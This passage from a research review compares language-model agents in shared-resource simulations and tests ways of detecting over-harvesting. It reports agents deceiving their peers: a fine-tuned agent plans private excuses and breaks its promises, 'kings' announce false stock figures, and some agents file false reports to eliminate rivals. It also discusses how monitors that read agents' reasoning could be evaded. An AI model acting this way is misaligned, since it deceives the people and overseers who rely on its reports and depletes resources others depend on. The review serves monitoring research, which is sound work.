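| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 0% | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 0% | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 40% | 10.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 12.0 |

Qwen 3.5 Flash was the only one of the eight models to complete any run without starvation when the lake's capacity fell to 65, although it had sometimes over-harvested the stable lake. It succeeded in only two of five runs (40 percent), so the ranking is uncertain. Mistral Large 3 kept the lake from collapsing for all 12 rounds in every run under both conditions, but an average of only 1.6 of its five agents survived. A lake can last even though the group has failed, because fewer agents are left to feed.

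Rehm counted a round as over-harvested when the group took more than half the lake's capacity. Like the ratio Gupta and colleagues used, this threshold stays the same as the stock shrinks, so it can miss over-exploitation once the stock is low. GovSim's published over-usage formula was even less useful here, because it flagged at most 1.08 percent of individual catches.

In another part of the experiment, the agents wrote laws as computer programs, and software tested each law on the current state of the lake before a vote. If a law would remove an agent only in a future crisis, this preview showed no removal. Rehm tested variations of one such law. Voters approved it on 8.3 percent of ballots when the removal was immediate and the preview named the agent, but on 54.7 percent when the removal was delayed. Two-thirds mentioned the delayed removal in their explanations, so many voters understood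 what the law would do. Still, a test in present conditions shows only what a rule does now. Because the laws are programs, researchers can also run them on hypothetical future states, and they could do the same with harvesting policies.

Early action may matter as much as early detection. In Rehm's runs, all seven groups that first removed a member by round 2 finished without starvation, compared with one of six that waited until round 6 or later. The samples are small, and groups that acted early may have been doing better anyway.

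### People and language models after sudden losses

A shock to the resource can show whether agents protect what is left. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a version of the orchard game Harvest. The orchard had six trees and up to 64 apples, and a tree disappeared permanently if someone took its last apple. Every scenario included a bot that over-harvested.

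The researchers also removed apples at random. They used nine scenarios, which combined one, two or three removal events with a 30, 50 or 70 percent chance of removing each apple. They did not remove apples from trees that had only one left. Some groups could communicate, with people using voice and GPT-4 agents using text.

They scored each group on the number of apples, the number of trees, equality and how often its members got to eat. For each measure, the score is

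(t + F × a + R × b) / (t + a + b)

where t is the number of steps before the disruption, a the number from the disruption to the worst point, and b the number from then to the end. F and R are the measure's average values in those last two periods, relative to a baseline. (The paper defines them as totals over time, but only averages give an undisturbed group a score of 1.) If a group averages 60 percent of the baseline for 50 steps and 90 percent for the next 100, after 100 normal steps, it scores 0.88.

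The overall result is the harmonic mean of the four scores, so one poor score lowers it sharply. If the number of trees scores 0.2 and the other three measures score 1, the result is 0.5, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.8.

People maintained high scores in all nine scenarios, with or without communication. GPT-4 agents that could not communicate did worse as the losses grew. Those that could communicate did well in several intermediate scenarios but much worse when losses were both frequent and severe. Testing with a single mild shock would therefore have overestimated how well the agents coped.

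People and GPT-4 agents were similar in how fast they collected apples and how evenly they shared them, but the GPT-4 groups left fewer apples and trees. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people avoided taking a tree's last apple, while GPT-4 agents tended to take it. If so, observers should watch what agents do when a tree has one apple left, since consumption and equality may not show which groups are depleting the trees. Equality was slightly lower when people could communicate, possibly because they kept the bot away from the trees.

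The researchers then ran a harder test, with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth. They tested only people because the GPT-4 groups had already exhausted the orchard before step 250 in the shorter game. The number of apples averaged about a quarter of the maximum, but about 60 percent of the trees survived. An alarm based only on apples could have signaled an approaching collapse even though most of the trees could still produce more.

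People and GPT-4 agents played the scenarios in order of increasing difficulty, so the results reflect both their response to shocks and what they had learned from earlier games. The results also may not apply to GPT-4's successors.

### A greedy newcomer

A group may also depend on its members' agreement to restrain themselves. To test this, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents play GovSim for three months, then added a fifth that had not seen their history and was told to maximize its own profit without caring about the others. The table compares the results with those of the original five-agent groups.

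| Measure | Original groups | With the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average survival time | 9.3 months | 6.6 months |
| Average catch per agent | 66.0 tons | 34.8 tons |
| Equality | 94.4% | 71.7% |
| Over-usage | 10.8% | 15.7% |

The survival rates correspond to 8 and 5 runs out of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Equality fell more. The newcomer missed three months of fishing, which would explain some of the fall, but equality would still have been 95 percent if everyone had otherwise shared a full lake equally for the whole game.

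In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large amount in its first month and less in later months, after discussions with the others. An alarm in the first month would have correctly detected over-harvesting but wrongly predicted a collapse. Finding out whether the group could persuade a newcomer to change would also have taken more than the first month.

The newcomer made the group larger as well as greedier. Four agents can sustainably take 12.5 units each from a full pool of 100, but five can take only 10 each. If the original four keep taking 12.5 and the newcomer takes a fair 10, the total is 60 and the harvest ratio is 1.20, even though no agent has become greedier. Adding a newcomer with the same instructions as the others would help separate the effect of its greed from the effect of the original agents not reducing their harvests.

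## Private plans, public promises and false reports

The greedy newcomer in GovSim over-harvested because it was instructed to care only about profit. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) produced a similar harvester through training alone. It also recorded what the agent wrote privately before each harvest and what it told the others afterwards, so the agent's plans, promises and catches can be compared month by month.

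### One exploitative agent among four ordinary ones

Kumar and colleagues started with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, and 1,625 everyday situations in which people use AI assistants. A second model wrote matching sets of about 12,000 articles, policy briefs, forum threads and similar documents about these situations. Most users in one set want to help other people, while most in another want to exploit them. In the exploitative set, a document about literature reviews might describe researchers who leave out contrary evidence to mislead funders. The team trained separate copies of Qwen on each set and put them in GovSim's fishery, where every agent had the same instruction to maximize its own long-term income.

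| Group | Runs that reached month 12 | Average survival (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Five original agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Four original, one trained on helpful users | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four original, one trained on exploitative users | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| Five trained on helpful users | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five trained on exploitative users | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |

In the first month, the agent trained on exploitative users caught 23.3 tons on average, while the other four agents caught 10 each. The group's harvest ratio was therefore about 1.27, and the lake held about 73 tons in month 2 instead of 100.

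The effect of a single exploitative agent also appeared in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, where none of the 15 mixed groups reached month 12. That evidence is weaker because only three of the five groups made up of OLMo's original agents lasted the full year.

### Excuses planned before the catch

In one run that Kumar and colleagues reproduce, the exploitative agent, Luke, takes 30 tons in the first month, then agrees to a limit of 10 when the others object. Before the second harvest, it privately decides to take 12 tons because an excess that small "can be easily explained away". After the harvest, it tells the others that it was making up for "a few months where I played it too safe". In the only earlier month, it had taken three times as much as anyone else. It plans another 12-ton catch in month 3 and then calls its overfishing "unintentional and not a pattern". In month 4, it takes 15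 of the remaining 30 tons, and the lake collapses.

Luke's catch of 12 tons was only a fifth more than he had promised, but it was twice his equal share of the sustainable harvest, which was 6 tons because the lake held just 60 tons by then. Even the agreed limit of 10 tons was too high, since five catches of that size would have left 10 tons to double to 20. The lake held 30 tons in month 4, so the other agents must have cut their catches below the limit.

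A second run shows the same problem more clearly. After taking 25 tons in the first month, Luke proposed a limit of 15 tons each, and the others accepted. The lake was about to hold 70 tons, so five catches of 15 tons would have emptied it. The other four agents stayed within the limit, taking 14, 14, 14 and 4 tons, but their total of 46 tons already exceeded the sustainable harvest of 35. Luke asked for 25 tons, received the last 24, and called this a miscalculation.

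An observer could have raised the alarm before anyone broke that agreement. The promised total of 75 tons was 2.14 times the sustainable harvest, and both numbers were available as soon as the agents agreed. This comparison doesn't require judging which agents are sincere.

### Three detectors on the same runs

These runs allow a comparison of three warning signs: a catch above the agent's equal share of the sustainable harvest, a catch above its latest promise, and a private plan to mislead the other agents. Kumar and colleagues counted a private text as a plan to mislead only if it explicitly proposed hiding or misrepresenting something. Two Claude models classified the texts without seeing which training each agent had received, although the writing style may sometimes have revealed it.

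They applied the same measures to an agent trained on stories about misaligned AI systems. Researchers had written those stories for earlier work on whether such text makes models behave badly.

| Warning sign | Earliest alarm | Agent trained on exploitative users | Agent trained on misaligned-AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private plan to mislead | Before the month 1 harvest | 15 of 15 runs | 0 of 15 runs |
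| First catch above 10 tons | After the month 1 harvest | 15 of 15 runs | 11 of 15 runs |
| Catch above own promise | After the month 2 harvest | 32 of 39 promises | 7 of 53 promises |
| Group reached month 12 | | 0 of 15 runs | 5 of 15 runs |

All three signs worked for the agent trained on exploitative users, which broke 82 percent of its checkable promises, but they appeared at different times. Groups collapsed in month 3.7 on average, so an alarm after the first harvest came almost three months before the collapse. Private text was available slightly earlier, while the lake was still full and someone could have blocked the catch. Agents made their first promises after the first harvest, so none could be broken until month 2, when the stock had already fallen by about a quarter.

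The agent trained on misaligned-AI stories was much harder to detect from what it wrote. In 102 private decisions it never planned to mislead anyone, and in 101 of them it described its own catch as cooperative, fair or sustainable. Yet 10 of its 15 groups collapsed. Its promises were also a poor guide, because it kept 46 of 53. The first catch was the only signal that identified it in most runs, raising an alarm in 11 of the 15. At least one of those alarms was false as a prediction of collapse, since five groups survived and only four runs began without an alarm.

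In the first month, the catch test raised no false alarms for the original agents or for the agent trained on helpful users, because they all took exactly 10 tons. Over a whole year it was less precise. All five groups of original agents survived, but 15 percent of their individual monthly catches exceeded the equal share, which would mean about nine false alarms in each 12-month run. Many could be trivial. If the stock dips to 98 tons, for example, the equal share becomes 9.8 tons, and every agent that still takes 10 triggers the alarm.

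Ignoring small excesses would remove such alarms, but the observer would have to decide which excesses are small enough to be harmless. The 51-ton group described earlier collapsed after exceeding the limit by 2 percent. Individual catches also identify the culprit best early on, because once Luke had reduced the stock, the other agents were exceeding their shares too.

The comparison gives no false-alarm rate for private text or broken promises because it covers only the replacement agents. An ordinary agent might also write about hiding a catch and then decide against it.

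### Intent as a warning sign

Checking private text did not identify more agents than checking the first catch in any of these tests. Kumar and colleagues also trained a third agent on documents about exploitative users that left out most descriptions of how AI assistants behave. Its first private text contained a plan to mislead in 10 of 15 runs, but its first catch was too large in all 15. It planned to mislead in 30 percent of all its decisions, compared with 68 percent for the original exploitative agent, yet its groups collapsed sooner, after 2.9 months on average. How often an agent wrote about deception was therefore a poor measure of the damage it did.

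Private text might be more useful for detecting an agent that harvests modestly at first and plans to take more later. None of these experiments systematically tested such an agent. The agents that planned to deceive also took too much straight away, so their catch was enough to detect them.

A general test of values would also have missed the agent trained on misaligned-AI stories. On a set of open-ended questions, a judge model rated its alignment at 85 out of 100, about the same as the original Qwen's 84. The agent trained on exploitative users scored 23. Agents with good intentions can still overfish. Groups of five agents trained on helpful users depleted the lake in most runs, while the original agents never did. Agents can also deplete a resource through shared mistakes, as in the long GovSim runs.

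The reasoning of powerful agents was similarly unreliable in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. In this simulation, three "peasants" draw from a shared pool of money that doubles each round up to $120, and a "king" then takes as much of the remainder as it likes. Two people read a sample of the agents' reasoning and classed each text as concerned with either joint outcomes or the agent's own payoff. They classed 57 percent of the texts by Llama-3.3-70B kings as concerned with joint outcomes, but the pool collapsed after two rounds in every run with that model.

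GPT-4o kings took about $15 a round through round 11 and then about $75 in round 12. In round 11, the king still justified restraint in its reasoning as a way to sustain the pool, though it mentioned that the next round would be the last. In round 12, it wrote that sustainability no longer mattered and took the larger sum. The king stated the change of plan only in the round when it acted, so someone reading its reasoning would have had time to block the withdrawal but no explicit warning in earlier rounds.

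Kumar and colleagues' agents wrote out their plans because the task prompted them to reason step by step, and they had no reason to expect an observer. A private plan to over-harvest is a good reason to raise an alarm. But finding no such plan is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that planned without writing anything down, or that expected someone to read its notes, might leave no record.

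### Strategies written as programs

An observer can rely more on a written strategy if the simulation executes exactly what is written. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes work by Willis and colleagues (2025), who asked language models to generate strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and then simulated populations that used those strategies. In that game, two players do best together if both cooperate, but each gains by betraying the other. The models showed systematic biases towards either aggression or cooperation.

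If fishing agents' strategies were written as programs, people could check them for behavior that has not yet appeared in harvest records. Under policy B, described earlier, agents take more once the stock falls below 95 tons, so records from a full lake can't show the increase. Someone with the program could read that part of the rule, and could run the program at every stock level before any agent caught a fish.

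Programs that respond to other agents are harder to check exhaustively. If the catch also depends on what each of five agents took the previous month, from 0 to 20 tons, there are about 412 million possible inputs. A computer can still test a large sample, and a reader can look for suspicious conditions, such as a different rule for the final month. But if the program asks a language model how much to catch during the game, reading the program beforehand reveals little about the harvest.

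### False figures for the stock

All the catch-based tests depend on an accurate figure for the stock. In another version of the experiment in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, only the king sees the stock, and it announces the size to the peasants before they choose. Across six models, the king announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, though nobody told it to lie. GPT-4o and o3 account for 83 of the 115 rounds because their stocks lasted longest, so the total is weaker evidence about the other four models.

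Kings from five of the six models usually understated the pool, which can persuade the peasants to take less and leave more for the king. GPT-4o-mini kings overstated it by an average of $26, which is the more dangerous error for an observer. If the pool holds $94 and the king announces $120, a combined harvest of $54 appears to have a ratio of 0.90 when the true ratio is 1.15. If the king instead announces a full pool as $90, the same harvest appears to have a ratio of 1.20 when the true ratio is 0.90, which would cause a false alarm.

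An observer who knows the regrowth rule and sees every harvest can often catch such lies without measuring the pool. Suppose the king announces $90 when the pool holds $120, and the group takes $60. The remaining $60 doubles, which brings the real pool back to $120. But if the announcement had been true, only $30 would have remained, and it would have doubled to $60. To stay consistent, the king must announce $60 next, and then an empty pool after another harvest of $60. A king that announces $90 again in the second round contradicts its first announcement.

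Being able to detect a false announcement did not stop o4-mini agents from depleting the pool. In a separate test, o4-mini had to work out the true pool from the previous round and judge whether the announcement was accurate. It answered all 50 questions correctly, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B answered no more than 6 percent correctly. In the game itself, however, groups of o4-mini agents lasted an average of 1.2 rounds, and the peasants took more than their fair share in 93 percent of their decisions.

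Misreporting did not clearly hasten collapse. The pool lasted an average of 4.5 rounds when an honest figure was available and 3.8 when the king could misstate it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The king's freedom to take everything caused most of the damage in both versions. Misreporting mainly benefited the king, whose average share of what the peasants left rose from 56 to 65 percent.

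Lying was also a poor predictor of depletion in a larger game. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 GPT-5-mini agents that build industry and armies, attack their neighbours and use up a shared "biosphere". Each turn, an agent can announce whom it will attack next, and the study counts the announcement as a lie if the agent's next action does not match it.

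By that measure, 44 percent of announcements were lies when agents had no instructions about lying, and 65 percent when they were permitted to lie. In later runs with permission to lie, the rate was between 65 and 70 percent. Most of the lies were threats after which the agent either did not attack or attacked a different target. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up at most about 2 percent of announcements. Some apparent lies may be changes of mind, because agents announce their actions one turn in advance.

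Groups with permission to lie ended with more of the biosphere intact than groups without it. When agents had no record of one another's honesty, the figures were 46 percent and 40 percent, and when they had one, 61 percent and 54 percent. A rising lie rate would therefore have been a misleading sign that the resource was in danger. The lies were about attacks, though, so these results do not show what would happen if agents lied about their harvests.

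The experimenters themselves falsely told the agents that green industry could restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the loss. The biosphere never regrew, so its sustainable harvest was zero and any use was over-exploitation. An observer could have discovered this by checking whether the stock ever rose.

Accurate information did not necessarily encourage restraint. When Bhandary and colleagues began telling agents the current size of a plentiful biosphere, the share of it left at the end fell from 73 to 57 percent. The agents may have used more because they could see that plenty remained.

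### Stock warnings that arrive late

Agents in the fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* receive an accurate stock figure and automatic warnings. The lake holds up to 3,000 fish. The stock grows logistically at a rate of 0.3 per round and collapses if fewer than 100 fish remain after a harvest. The agents receive a warning when the stock is below 1,200 fish (40 percent of capacity) and a more urgent one when it is below 600 (20 percent).

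Both thresholds are below 1,500 fish, the level at which regrowth is greatest. By the time the first warning appears, further losses slow regrowth, so the same catch does more harm each round. The maximum sustainable yield is 225 fish a round. The table shows what happens if a group takes a constant catch from a full lake, with rounds counted from the first harvest.

| Total catch per round | Catch divided by maximum sustainable yield | First stock warning | Collapse | Lead time of the warning |
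|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.33 | Round 19 | Round 24 | 5 rounds |
| 400 | 1.78 | Round 10 | Round 13 | 3 rounds |
| 600 | 2.67 | Round 6 | Round 7 | 1 round |
| 1,600 | 7.11 | Never | Round 2 | None |

Each agent can take up to 100 fish a round, so four agents could take 400 and sixteen could take 1,600. In the sixteen-agent case, the stock is still at 54 percent of capacity when the agents begin the harvest that destroys it. The urgent warning is even less useful because, for groups taking 400 or 600 fish, it appears at the start of the round in which the lake collapses.

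The simulation lasts only 15 rounds, and the agents spend the first one talking. A group that took 300 fish a round would finish without a warning, even though it had over-exploited the lake throughout. Comparing its catch with the maximum sustainable yield would raise an alarm after the first harvest, 23 rounds before the collapse. That alarm could be false if the group meant to take large catches only while the lake was full, but a few more rounds would show whether it did, long before the stock reached 1,200.

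### Agents that report one another

Agents in this fishery can also report one another for breaking its rules, which include fishing sustainably and reporting honestly. Since every agent sees the others' catches, a report could arrive well before a stock warning. In the group taking 400 fish, an agent that saw the first harvest could report it in round 2, which was 11 rounds before the collapse.

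The value of such reports depends on who makes them and why. The researchers mixed equal numbers of compliant and badly behaved agents. They produced some of the badly behaved agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code, and others by telling a model to win at all costs. In the simplest version, any report removed the agent it named from the game.

The agents trained on bad advice filed mostly accurate reports in the fishery but often filed false ones in simulations of advertising and chatbot competition. Their fishery reports were probably more accurate because a rival's overfishing reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent gains by accurately reporting who overfished. Agents told to win at all costs filed many false reports and removed so many competitors that the fishery simulations ended within three rounds.

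The researchers then tried four ways to make the system more robust. The table gives the score for each in the fishery. A score of 1 means the system removed rule-breakers no more selectively than chance, and higher is better.

| How the system handles reports | Trained on bad advice | Told to win at all costs | Told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes anyone reported | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
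| Checks each report with a small model | 3.76 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Also removes agents that file false reports | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.45 |
| Weights reports by the reporter's record | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Penalizes repeated false reports more heavily | 4.47 | 1.91 | 2.23 |

When the system weights reports by the reporter's record, an agent with v valid reports and f false ones has a reliability of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

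An agent can exploit this by mixing true and false reports. With ten of each, its reliability is still 0.52, not far below the starting value of 0.67. The last method makes each false report more costly than the one before:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

With k set to 3, the same agent's reliability falls to 0.07, and the system largely ignores it. This method ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, but no method was best in all of them.

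The small model that checks reports is given only what agents do and say publicly, because an outside platform would rarely have access to their private reasoning. The scores cover every kind of rule-breaking and do not show how long before depletion the first accurate report of overfishing came. Measuring that would require knowing the round of each such report and the fish stock at the time, including in groups whose lake survived.
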